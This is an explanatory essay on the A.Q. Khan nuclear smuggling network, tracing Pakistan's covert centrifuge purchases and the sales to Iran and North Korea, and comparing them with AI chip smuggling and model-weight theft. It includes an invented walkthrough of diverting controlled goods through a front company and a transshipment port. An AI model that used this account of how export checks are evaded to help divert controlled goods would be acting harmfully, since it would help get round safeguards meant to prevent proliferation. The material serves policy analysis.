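# The A.Q. Khan nuclear smuggling network compared with the smuggling of AI chips and the theft of model weights

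## Why centrifuges, AI chips and model weights are controlled

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who built up his country's uranium enrichment programme and then, from the late 1980s to 2003, sold the technology abroad. He worked with a loose network of engineers, traders and manufacturers on several continents. Its known customers were Iran, North Korea and Libya. The goods travelled through front companies, whose stated business hid the real buyer or purpose, and through ports where cargo changes ships. Laufer cautioned in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2005) that nobody outside the network knew the full extent of the trade.

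Two decades later, a comparable trade has grown up around artificial intelligence. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers have sent such chips there, also through front companies and transit ports. A thief can also steal a trained AI model by copying its weights, the file in which the model is stored. Writers on AI policy often compare these problems with nuclear smuggling. How well the comparison fits depends partly on what these goods are and how governments try to control them.

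### What a gas centrifuge does

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. About seven atoms in every thousand are uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons programmes aim for about 90 per cent.

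Uranium-235 is hard to separate from uranium-238 because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by little more than 1 per cent. A gas centrifuge uses that difference in weight. Operators convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride and feed it as a gas into a thin cylinder that spins at very high speed in a vacuum. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle, so the machine can draw off two streams, one of them very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine adds so little, engineers pipe the richer stream through a "cascade" of hundreds or thousands of them, which has to run for months without its rotors failing. Specialists in arms control generally regard making enriched uranium, rather than designing the bomb, as the main barrier to a uranium weapon.

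The same plant can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for a bomb. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Raising that share to 4 per cent, for reactor fuel, means removing about 825 of the other atoms, which leaves 7 in 175. Raising it to roughly 90 per cent, for a bomb, means removing only about 167 more, which leaves 7 in 8. This calculation ignores losses, but the proportion is about right. A state that can make reactor fuel has therefore done most of the work needed to make bomb material, and an inspector cannot tell from the machines whether it intends to go further.

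A centrifuge plant also needs an enormous number of parts. Laufer estimates that the P-2, the more advanced of the two Pakistani models the network sold, has around 100 parts, so a plant of 10,000 machines needs about a million. Some of those parts have few other uses. But many, such as pumps, valves and lengths of high-strength aluminium tube, are dual-use, meaning that ordinary industry buys them too, so a buyer can always name an innocent purpose for them.

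### The chain of export control

To control exports, governments list the goods they worry about by technical specification, such as metals above a certain strength or chips above a certain computing power. The exporting states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group share common lists for nuclear export control, which cover dual-use items as well as specifically nuclear ones.

A company that wants to export a listed item must check whether sending it to a particular country requires an export licence, which is government permission for the sale. Often it does not, because a rule may apply to some countries and not others. When a licence is required, officials consider the goods, the buyer and the stated use. For some destinations they apply a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse nearly every application. The US Commerce Department also publishes an Entity List of foreign parties that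 can receive controlled American goods only under a licence, which the department usually refuses.

The whole licence application depends on the declared end user, the person or organisation that will finally use the goods. The exporter may never have met them. Licensing officers rely on a signed statement, a company register and whatever an intelligence agency has chosen to tell them.

The remaining safeguard is the end-use check, in which officials visit the buyer. They can go before granting a licence, to see whether the buyer exists and does what it claims, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are there. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, made about 1,000 checks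 in 2021, only about a tenth of them before a licence was granted. That is not many for a bureau that polices American dual-use goods worldwide.

### An invented shipment, from order to delivery

Suppose a government wants 200 vacuum pumps for a secret enrichment plant, and the best ones come from a factory in Europe. The factory's government would refuse an export licence for that destination, so the buyer's purchasing agent doesn't apply for one. Instead, he registers a company called Palm Harbour Foods in a Gulf port, with an office, a bank account and a website that presents it as a food business.

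In March Palm Harbour orders the pumps for a freeze-drying plant. Food companies buy such pumps, so nobody at the factory finds the order suspicious. The sales manager fills in the licence application and attaches the customer's signed statement of use. An official compares the names on it with the lists of barred parties and finds no match, because the company is two months old. No intelligence agency has heard of it either. The official approves the sale in June.

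The pumps sail in July. So far the papers are accurate about the goods, the price, the ship and the port, and false only about who will use the pumps. At the port the crates enter a free zone, where cargo can land and leave again without formally entering the country. Palm Harbour sells the pumps, on paper, to a second trading firm. A shipping agent who knows nothing about enrichment books them onto another ship with new documents that describe farm machinery and name a new destination. In September technicians unpack them at the enrichment plant. A consular official visits Palm Harbour the following spring and finds the door locked.

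This is diversion, meaning that controlled goods have gone to a user and a country other than the declared ones. The front company got around the licensing check because the official assessed it instead of the real buyer. Sending the pumps through a transshipment hub then broke the paper trail between the factory and the real destination. The port legitimately handles thousands of re-exports, so this one did not stand out. An end-use check before June might have caught the scheme, but by spring a check could only establish that the pumps were gone.

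The people at the factory in this story are deceived, but in real cases it is often harder to tell what a supplier knew. Laufer records that a Malaysian company made aluminium centrifuge parts that went to front companies in Dubai, and that its representatives later acknowledged the work but said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A plausible civilian use makes a supplier less likely to question the buyer, and it can later help the supplier defend itself against prosecution.

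### Chips, servers and weights

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of calculations at the same time, which training and running an AI model require. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Very few factories can make them, and as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains, they also depend on a specialised kind of memory that is in short supply. Most are sold inside servers, cabinet-mounted computers that hold eight or more chips along with memory and cooling, and a data centre links many servers together. Grunewald and Fist estimated in 2023 that a developer needed thousands or even tens of thousands of chips to build one of the most advanced models of the time. One smuggled server is useful to a laboratory but does not make its owner a leading AI power, just as one centrifuge is not enough to make a bomb.

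AI chips are used to produce model weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. During training, the developer's computers process vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model performs well. The final numbers contain what the model has learned, and copying them costs almost nothing, even if training was very expensive. Anyone who has a copy and enough chips to run the model can use it without the developer's permission or knowledge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that such a person could also remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harmful work.

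### American chip rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the controls since then have broadly aimed to limit the computing power with which Chinese companies can develop and deploy frontier AI for military and civilian purposes. In 2023 the Commerce Department extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. That still left an opening like the one in the Palm Harbour case. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes sellers who shipped chips without a licence to a buyer that was on paper a Singaporean firm and is now under investigation. A rule of 19 November 2026 added licence requirements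 for Singapore and four other countries where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a risk of diversion. It also removed a January 2025 control on model weights.

Meanwhile Washington has reopened part of the direct trade. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

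US-approved chips have not always been delivered, because Beijing has restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, and quotes Nvidia's announcement in November that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. Whether a shipment of chips is contraband therefore depends on the model, the buyer and the month, an ambiguity that never applied to centrifuge exports to the Khan network's customers.

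### Who draws the nuclear comparison, and why

In a single sentence in October 2023, Grunewald and Fist wrote that Iran and North Korea had built their nuclear programmes by smuggling dual-use goods, and offered this as a direct analogy for what China might do with chips. They thought chip smuggling was still small, probably hundreds of chips a year, and mostly the work of independent entrepreneurs. They expected it to grow and become better organised as AI became a higher priority for the Chinese state, and used the nuclear cases as evidence that a determined state can supply a strategic programme by smuggling. They estimated that a concerted effort could bring in thousands or tens of thousands of chips a year, but stressed that they had little solid data.

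Their main proposal deals with the weakness that let Palm Harbour succeed. BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be, so they suggested a registry of owners and random inspections. If *S* is the number of controlled chips abroad, *N* the size of the loss worth detecting and *p* the confidence required, the number of inspections is

ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*).

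If 10,000 of a million chips abroad were missing, inspectors would have to look for 229 chips chosen at random to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gone. Each chip chosen has a 99 per cent chance of still being in its place, so all 229 would be there only about one time in ten. Such checks are cheap, and they would work better for chips than for centrifuge parts, because chips carry individual identities and mostly sit in large data centres. But they can only reveal that chips have gone missing on a large scale, not recover them, and they depend on a registry that covers the chips.

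In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go much further. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", with a licence for each sale, notice of every resale and inspectors to check that chips are at their recorded locations. They argue that chips and enriched uranium are both very hard to make, and that the amount someone has limits what they can do, since more computing power yields a more capable model, much as more fissile material can yield a bigger explosion. For weights, they want the kind of secrecy given to weapons designs, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

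Hendrycks and colleagues don't mention A.Q. Khan. Their precedents are treaties, supplier agreements and the securing of Soviet uranium after 1991, all cases in which governments kept control of dangerous material. Governments lost that control to the Khan network, which dealt mainly in machines and parts. This arguably makes it a closer precedent for chips. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like enriched uranium, because people run large numbers of chips to make something else. On that reading, model weights are the enriched product.

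The two works also focus on different adversaries. Grunewald and Fist worry chiefly about China. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep chips and weights from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, and they hope that China will help. They think it implausible that American companies could protect their weights against a superpower, and would settle for defences that stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Khan's customers were more like these pariah states than like China. Iran, North Korea and Libya were isolated states with limited industry, buying what they could not easily make, whereas China has a large electronics industry and produces its own AI chips, though they are slower.

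## Khan's purchasing for Pakistan and the first sales to Iran

In the 1970s Pakistan had much in common with Khan's later customers. It had little industry, its rival India had defeated it in the war of 1971 and tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Western governments did not want it to have an enrichment plant. Khan spent about ten years getting around those governments for Pakistan. By his first sale to Iran, he already had the designs, the suppliers and the shipping route.

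### The theft from Urenco

Khan moved to Europe in 1961 and trained there as a metallurgist. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a laboratory in Amsterdam that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Urenco is a British, German and Dutch consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. At FDO, Khan worked on strengthening the metal parts of centrifuges. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo. Laufer notes that Khan had no clearance for the plant, but his employers let him go there many times.

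In September 1974, four months after the Indian test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered his services. Late that year Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, into Dutch, and left him alone with the documents for 16 days. VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), a Dutch broadcaster's account of a secret 1979 government inquiry, reports that FDO also needed English versions of some manufacturing reports, and that Khan offered his wife as translator and took the classified papers home. An appendix to the inquiry links these translations to the 4-M, the most modern Dutch centrifuge of the time.

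Specialists disagree about which European centrifuge was the basis for the P-1, the first model that Pakistan built and later sold. Laufer traces it to the German G-1. Mark Hibbs concluded in the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel* in January 2005, from evidence gathered in Iran and Libya, that it drew on the Dutch 4-M. An official who had worked on the Iran and Libya investigations told the journal that any report equating the P-1 with the G-1 was mistaken, according to the Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade's *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005). Hibbs's conclusion was awkward for the Dutch government, which had always maintained that Khan took only outdated designs.

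Dutch intelligence officers began watching Khan soon after he started at FDO, because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own work. Frits Veerman, a colleague, told the Dutch security service, the BVD, that Khan was spying for Pakistan. The BVD already knew, according to the Dutch Socialist Party's article *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016). In October 1975 FDO moved Khan off enrichment work. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Pakistan could not make the parts itself, so the contact list was probably as valuable as the blueprints.

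### The Dutch prosecution and the CIA

The Dutch were slow to tell their partners. In January 1980, a British MP asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch government had waited four years to inform Britain, and she declined to discuss the findings of the Dutch inquiry (Hansard, 1980). The following month, the Dutch parliament received an edited version of the inquiry's report. The archive site Kernenergie in Nederland notes that this version did not mention the 4-M. The original, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), stayed secret until December 2005.

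Prosecutors announced a criminal inquiry in 1981 but issued no arrest warrant, because extradition was impossible. Their eventual case covered only two letters in which Khan had asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components, not the documents he had read at Almelo or taken home. In 1983 a court in Amsterdam sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. Two years later an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not received a proper summons. The prosecutors did not try again because they could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or recover the papers he had taken there.

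In August 2005 the former prime minister Ruud Lubbers gave another reason for Dutch inaction. He said the authorities had held off in 1975 and 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more about Khan's activities (Expatica, *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go*, 2005). He added that the BVD had also asked his ministry not to act in 1975 (Rediff, 2005).

Lubbers was minister of economic affairs in 1975 and prime minister in 1986, so he was well placed to know. But the evidence for his claim is almost entirely testimony, some of it about events thirty years earlier. The *New York Times* had reported in December 2004 that the CIA twice stopped the Dutch from arresting Khan, which lends Lubbers some support, though the paper placed the first occasion in the late 1970s. A US State Department spokesman neither confirmed nor denied the story. AFP reported that Anita Leeser, the judge who had sentenced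 Khan, then told Dutch television that his file had vanished from the court archive and that she suspected the CIA. She had found the file missing some years before but connected it with the CIA only after hearing Lubbers, so her suspicion adds little to his testimony. A request from Washington would also not explain why Khan could walk around Almelo without clearance in 1972.

### How Pakistan bought its centrifuges

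Pakistan was buying centrifuge equipment before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for inverters, which control centrifuge motors. In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan his own enrichment organisation, later renamed Khan Research Laboratories (KRL). It first enriched uranium in April 1978.

Nobody would have licensed the sale of complete centrifuges to Pakistan, so its agents bought parts, materials and machine tools for making more parts. The export lists of the time described whole machines and plants better than their parts. A buyer who had studied a list could order something that fell just short of its specifications and have his own workshop finish it. Some orders were very large. In 1980 the Dutch government told parliament that a company in the Netherlands had exported 6,500 specially hard tubes. *The Khan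 Affair* (1980), a report home from the US Embassy in The Hague, records that American diplomats had learned the supplier's name. Even FDO traded with Pakistan after Khan left, and the released government papers in Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB* include a summary of its deals.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' summary of a study of nuclear black markets, Pakistan's buyers worked through embassies, front companies, friendly countries and Pakistanis living abroad, named false end users, and paid whatever a deal required. The study put most of the blame on weak export controls and on suppliers who reasoned that if they refused, somebody else would sell. Pakistan also paid European engineers well for single jobs, which they could regard as ordinary consulting. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and friend of Khan's from his student days in Delft, claimed to have worked with "maybe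 even 1,000" European companies.

Slebos was still supplying Pakistan decades later, sometimes with quite ordinary goods. In December 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of exporting graphite, bearings, pressure gauges, rubber seals and an industrial chemical without a licence. The recipient was the Institute for Industrial Automation, which many people believed was KRL's purchasing arm (Slijper, 2005, *Key Khan network middleman convicted*). An official who didn't know about this suspected link would have had no reason to question a shipment of bearings.

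### Why Dubai

Dubai was the main transit point from the late 1970s. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) cites reports from as early as 1980 that Canadian equipment for Pakistan was passing through a trading company there. Dubai lies between Europe and Pakistan and just across the Gulf from Iran, and its economy already depended on re-exporting goods.

A text that Fox News published as a report by ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence service, gives an insider's explanation of Dubai's appeal. It reads more like a defence of Khan, and its author plays down nearly everything he sold, but had less reason to mislead readers about Dubai. The author writes that the emirate had no customs formalities or restrictions on moving money, so suppliers from all over Europe came regularly to discuss offers and orders. Khan's staff grew tired of carrying drawings back and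 forth, so they rented a flat there and kept copies of almost all the drawings in it.

Khan's network relabelled crates in Dubai, and the flat let it meet suppliers and customers there too, without bringing them to Pakistan. A supplier could fly in, look at a drawing, quote a price and leave.

### From buyer to seller

By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, and KRL was moving from the P-1 centrifuge to the P-2, which can spin about twice as fast. Khan therefore had P-1 parts he no longer needed. He also reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's programme required. Western intelligence services knew about his purchases but apparently assumed they were all for Pakistan. The mistake is understandable, because an export business that used the same firms, port and goods as the import business would have looked much the same from outside.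 In a thesis that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarised in 2005, Christopher Clary argued that the export business had evolved out of part of the import business.

Khan then went looking for customers. From 1987 KRL published technical papers on centrifuges that showed readers what the laboratory could do, including details that Western governments would normally have classified. In 1995 inspectors in Iraq found a 1990 memo indicating that Khan had offered Saddam Hussein's government a bomb design and help with enrichment, with European materials to be sent through a company he owned in Dubai. The Iraqis apparently suspected a trap and turned him down. Investigators never established whether the memo was authentic.

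### Iran's purchase of 1987

Iran had first tried to buy nuclear technology openly. Its officials told inspectors that contracts worth about $10 billion with Western companies went unfulfilled after the 1979 revolution, and that approaches to Argentina, India and the Soviet Union also failed. In the mid-1980s Iran decided to get enrichment technology on the black market. On 28 February 1987 the head of its atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister that the work "should be treated fully confidentially", and the prime minister endorsed the letter five days later. These details come from *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compared Iran's statements with interviews, purchase records and what members of the network had told it.

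That year three Iranian officials met Khan's associates in Dubai to agree on a five-phase supply plan, Mishra writes. Corera writes in *The nuclear shopping-mall* that the deal took place in a hotel room and that the Iranians paid around $3 million for a set of designs. Other accounts cast doubt on this often-repeated figure. B.S.A. Tahir, later Khan's chief lieutenant, told Malaysian police that Iran paid about $3 million for parts that arrived in 1994 or 1995. According to the Fox text, the Iranians paid $5 million to a trader in Dubai, and part of the money went into an account under a false name that Khan could use. These may be separate payments, or different recollections of the same one.

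In January 2005 Iranian officials showed inspectors a single handwritten page and said it was the only surviving record of the 1987 offer. The page had no date, name or signature, according to Goldschmidt (2005), then the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards. It listed a disassembled sample centrifuge, drawings and calculations for a complete plant, and materials for 2,000 centrifuges. The officials said Iran had taken only drawings, specifications and parts of one or two centrifuges.

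By November the Iranians had found many more papers. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) says these included detailed P-1 drawings, instructions for making and assembling the parts, and the layout of a hall for six cascades of 168 machines. One document dealt with turning uranium hexafluoride into metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape used in bombs rather than power stations. The Iranians said the network had supplied it without being asked. In 2007 the IAEA had seen no sign that Iran had used the document, and found Iran's account of the P-1 purchase consistent with its other information, although Iran had already been wrong about what its own files contained.

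Iran made little progress with the drawings, which gave each part's dimensions but not the workshop skill needed to achieve them. By its own account, it had only three researchers on the project between 1987 and 1993, and they did not ask the network for help. They tried to understand how the machines behaved and to have parts made in Iran.

### The second deal, and the complaints

Contact resumed in 1993. Iranian officials say that the network approached an Iranian company with an offer, but the IAEA could not confirm this. Members of the network gave conflicting accounts of what led to the deal. Each side had a motive to say that the other started it, because making the first move would make Iran look like a determined buyer or the network look like an aggressive seller.

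Under the new deal, Iran received components for 500 P-1 centrifuges between 1994 and 1996, along with a second copy of drawings it already had. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of these goods, so the network seems to have filled Iran's order with goods meant for Libya. Shipping documents confirm deliveries in 1994 and 1995, which contradicts the Pakistani government's claim that transfers to Iran had ended in 1991.

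Many of the parts were poor. Iranian officials described up to ten meetings between 1996 and 1999 at which they complained about quality and asked how to make the machines work. The technical questions that Iranian staff put to the network support this account. In 2007 the officials said that the network had given them a full set of general P-2 drawings in Dubai in 1996 to make amends, and key members of the network confirmed it. The 2007 statement is hard to reconcile with Iran's claim in 2005 that it never discussed the P-2 design with the network between 1996 and 1999.

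Iran also insisted that it did nothing with the P-2 drawings until 2002, when it hired a private company to build a modified version. The company's owner obtained 150 magnets for the machines and tried to buy tens of thousands more, which suggests plans for a plant rather than just an experiment. His suppliers cancelled the orders. Tahir claimed that Iran had also received three complete P-2 centrifuges in the 1990s. The IAEA investigated, and in 2007 it had no credible information that Iran had acquired P-2 machines or parts in that period. Iran's dealings with the network seem to have ended around 1999.

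### Khan's side of the story

In the version that Fox News published, KRL gave Iran "some drawings and components" for research, under political pressure and with the approval of the prime minister's defence adviser. Later it sent some old P-1 parts it no longer used. The author insists that all of this was not enough for even a small pilot plant, and that nobody in Pakistan believed such "technologically backward countries" could do anything useful with it.

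This account partly matches the other evidence, since Iran complained about bad parts and a laboratory clearing out its stores would have had plenty of them. But the author leaves out the P-2 drawings and the offer of a complete plant with materials for 2,000 machines. A $5 million sale is also hard to describe as a gesture of friendship, even if some of the money went, as he says, to welfare projects in Pakistan.

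The Fox account is least convincing about the uranium. Inspectors in Iran had found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared, according to an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Iran attributed them to contamination from imported parts. The Fox account calls the presence of such traces "highly unlikely", then concedes that a KRL component might have carried some. If the parts were old KRL stock, as it maintains, contamination would be expected. The matter was not fully settled, though, because samples from a place outside Iran where the network had supposedly stored the parts showed no nuclear material, and late in 2005 the IAEA was still trying to explain all the particles.

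### What Iran built

According to Iran, its engineers ran P-1 centrifuges successfully at the end of the 1990s and fed uranium hexafluoride into one for the first time in 1999. Iran then bought vacuum equipment, high-strength aluminium and a very strong type of steel abroad, while domestic workshops, most of them under military industrial organisations, made the components. Iran chose Natanz, in the centre of the country, for a full-scale plant.

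IAEA inspectors went there in February 2003, after an Iranian opposition group disclosed the site. They found a working cascade and an empty hall with room for 50,000 machines. Corera recounts that one of the inspectors, Olli Heinonen, asked his escort how Iran had done it, and the escort said the information came from the internet. A British inspector who had worked for Urenco in the early 1970s later recognised the machines down to the tolerances of individual parts.

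By November 2007 Iran had installed 18 cascades of 164 machines, or 2,952 centrifuges, and was enriching uranium to about 4 per cent. That is nearly six times as many machines as the network had sent parts for, and Iran went on to develop faster models. The hardware the network supplied was defective and made up a small part of what Iran eventually used. The network's designs mattered far more, because Iran could keep making machines from them after the deliveries stopped.

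By June 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. At that level, about 12 of the 1,000 atoms of natural uranium described earlier remain, 7 of them uranium-235, and only about four more of the others have to be removed to reach bomb grade. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of this material when Israel, soon followed by the United States, began bombing its nuclear sites that month. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said that with further work it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, but before the bombing the agency had no credible indication of a current one.

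The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had declared a fourth, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing started, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also could not verify what had happened to the 440.9 kg.

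The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran has told the IAEA that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further strikes on its nuclear facilities, but says it will resume inspections when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling" (quoted in Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

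Some of the centrifuges may have survived. Israeli intelligence officers believe that Iran moved thousands of them into tunnels at a site called Pickaxe Mountain in the autumn of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction at the site in 2026 than at any earlier time, but satellite images cannot show whether any centrifuges are inside or running.

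## North Korea and the role of the Pakistani state

Of Khan's known sales, the one to North Korea is the most likely to have had the Pakistani state behind it. North Korea seems to have dealt directly with Khan and his colleagues at KRL, the state laboratory he ran, whereas Iran bought its centrifuge drawings from traders in Dubai. The main account is *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter of *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. The chapter reports no known role for Khan's foreign partners, except perhaps as sellers of components. At least some of the goods probably left Pakistan on aircraft connected with its air force, at a time when Pakistan was buying missiles from North Korea.

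### What North Korea received

Pervez Musharraf, the general who took power in Pakistan in 1999, gave the most detailed description of Khan's help to North Korea in his 2006 memoir. He wrote that Khan had supplied nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, a flow meter and special oils, and had coached the North Koreans and let them visit secret centrifuge plants. A year earlier Musharraf had put the number of centrifuges at "probably a dozen", and reports of Khan's confession before the memoir had mentioned only P-1s. Musharraf had an interest in blaming Khan but no obvious reason to inflate the number, and Western governments also believed it was about 20. According to a Pakistani official, Khan's signed confession described the machines as old and discarded, and also listed drawings, technical data and depleted uranium hexafluoride.

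The dates of the transfers are uncertain. Laufer puts the first around 1997 and says they are believed to have continued until 2003, whereas Pakistan says they stopped in 2001. The CIA concluded that North Korea's centrifuge programme began in 2000, basing this partly on images of unmarked containers on Pakistani C-130 transport planes.

Twenty centrifuges cannot make enough material for a bomb, but engineers can copy them. Khan reportedly also supplied a shopping list so that North Korea could buy parts directly from foreign companies. From 2000 North Korea tried to do this on an industrial scale. In April 2003 the French, German and Egyptian authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal that was carrying 22 tonnes of German aluminium tubes, which matched the specifications for centrifuge casings. The buyers had named a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the end user. They wanted 200 tonnes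 in all, enough for 3,500 to 4,000 centrifuges by the IISS dossier's estimate.

North Korea had a particular reason to want enrichment because in 1994 it had agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme, its other route to a bomb. When American officials confronted it about enrichment in October 2002, the agreement collapsed and North Korea went back to plutonium, which it used in its first nuclear test in 2006. Khan's help had therefore done serious diplomatic damage before anyone outside the country knew whether the centrifuges worked.

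### What Hecker saw

In 2007 the IISS researchers had no evidence that North Korea could make highly enriched uranium. On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took the American scientist Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to a new building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker described a small industrial-scale plant with 2,000 centrifuges. His hosts said it was already producing low-enriched uranium. In an article the following month, Hecker (2010) wrote that he was not surprised North Korea had an enrichment programme, but was "stunned" by the plant's size and sophistication.

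The North Koreans claimed an annual capacity of 8,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. That was more than twice the estimate for Iran's plant at Natanz at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. The claimed capacity works out to four units per machine, roughly what specialists expect of a P-2 and several times what Iran was getting from its P-1s. If true, the claim supports Musharraf's belated mention of P-2s. The technicians told Hecker that they had based their machines on designs used by Urenco and by a Japanese plant at Rokkasho-mura. Khan's machines were also based on Urenco designs, but the Japanese connection is doubtful. The technicians also admitted for the first time that North Korea could make its own uranium hexafluoride.

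Hecker had no inspection powers and had to take his hosts' word for what the plant was producing. North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009 and has not let them back. They have never examined a North Korean centrifuge or taken samples like those that revealed the foreign origin of Iran's centrifuges.

The IAEA now relies on satellite images and open sources. On 18 November 2026 Rafael Grossi reported that North Korea had begun another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). North Korea is also believed to enrich uranium at Kangson and Kusong, and earlier in the year the IAEA identified an additional enrichment facility at Yongbyon. Grossi said that the country continues to expand its production of weapons-grade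 material, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). No one outside North Korea knows how much its current centrifuges are based on Khan's samples.

### Missiles for centrifuges?

By the early 1990s Pakistan could make nuclear weapons but had few ways of delivering them. American sanctions had stopped delivery of F-16 fighters it had already bought, and most European suppliers had agreed not to sell missile technology. India was developing ballistic missiles. North Korea was willing to sell the No-dong, a missile with a range of 1,000 to 1,500 km. Pakistani officials went to see a prototype in 1992, and in November 1995 the two countries apparently agreed on a sale of 12 to 25 missiles. KRL, which was responsible for Pakistan's liquid-fuel missiles, tested its version of the No-dong, the Ghauri, in April 1998. Laufer counts at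 least 13 visits by Khan to North Korea.

Many analysts believe that Pakistan traded centrifuges for the missiles. Hwang Jang Yop, a senior North Korean official who defected, dated such a deal to the summer of 1996. The other evidence is circumstantial. In 1996 Pakistan's foreign currency reserves covered only three weeks of imports, so barter would have been attractive. There is also little public evidence that North Korea paid Khan or his associates for the centrifuges. The Pakistani government would have had good reason to publish such evidence, because the payments would have made the deal look like Khan's private business.

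Successive Pakistani governments have insisted that they paid $210 million in cash for the No-dong missiles and the technology together. The IISS dossier could not confirm this but gives figures that make it plausible. Estimates put the price of North Korea's shorter-range missiles at $1.5–2 million each and that of the longer-range Taepo-dong at $6 million. Even at the higher price, 25 missiles would have cost only $150 million. Pakistan had a defence budget of about $3 billion a year and imported arms worth $819 million around 1995–96 despite the financial crisis. It could have afforded the No-dongs, so its shortage of currency is weak evidence for barter.

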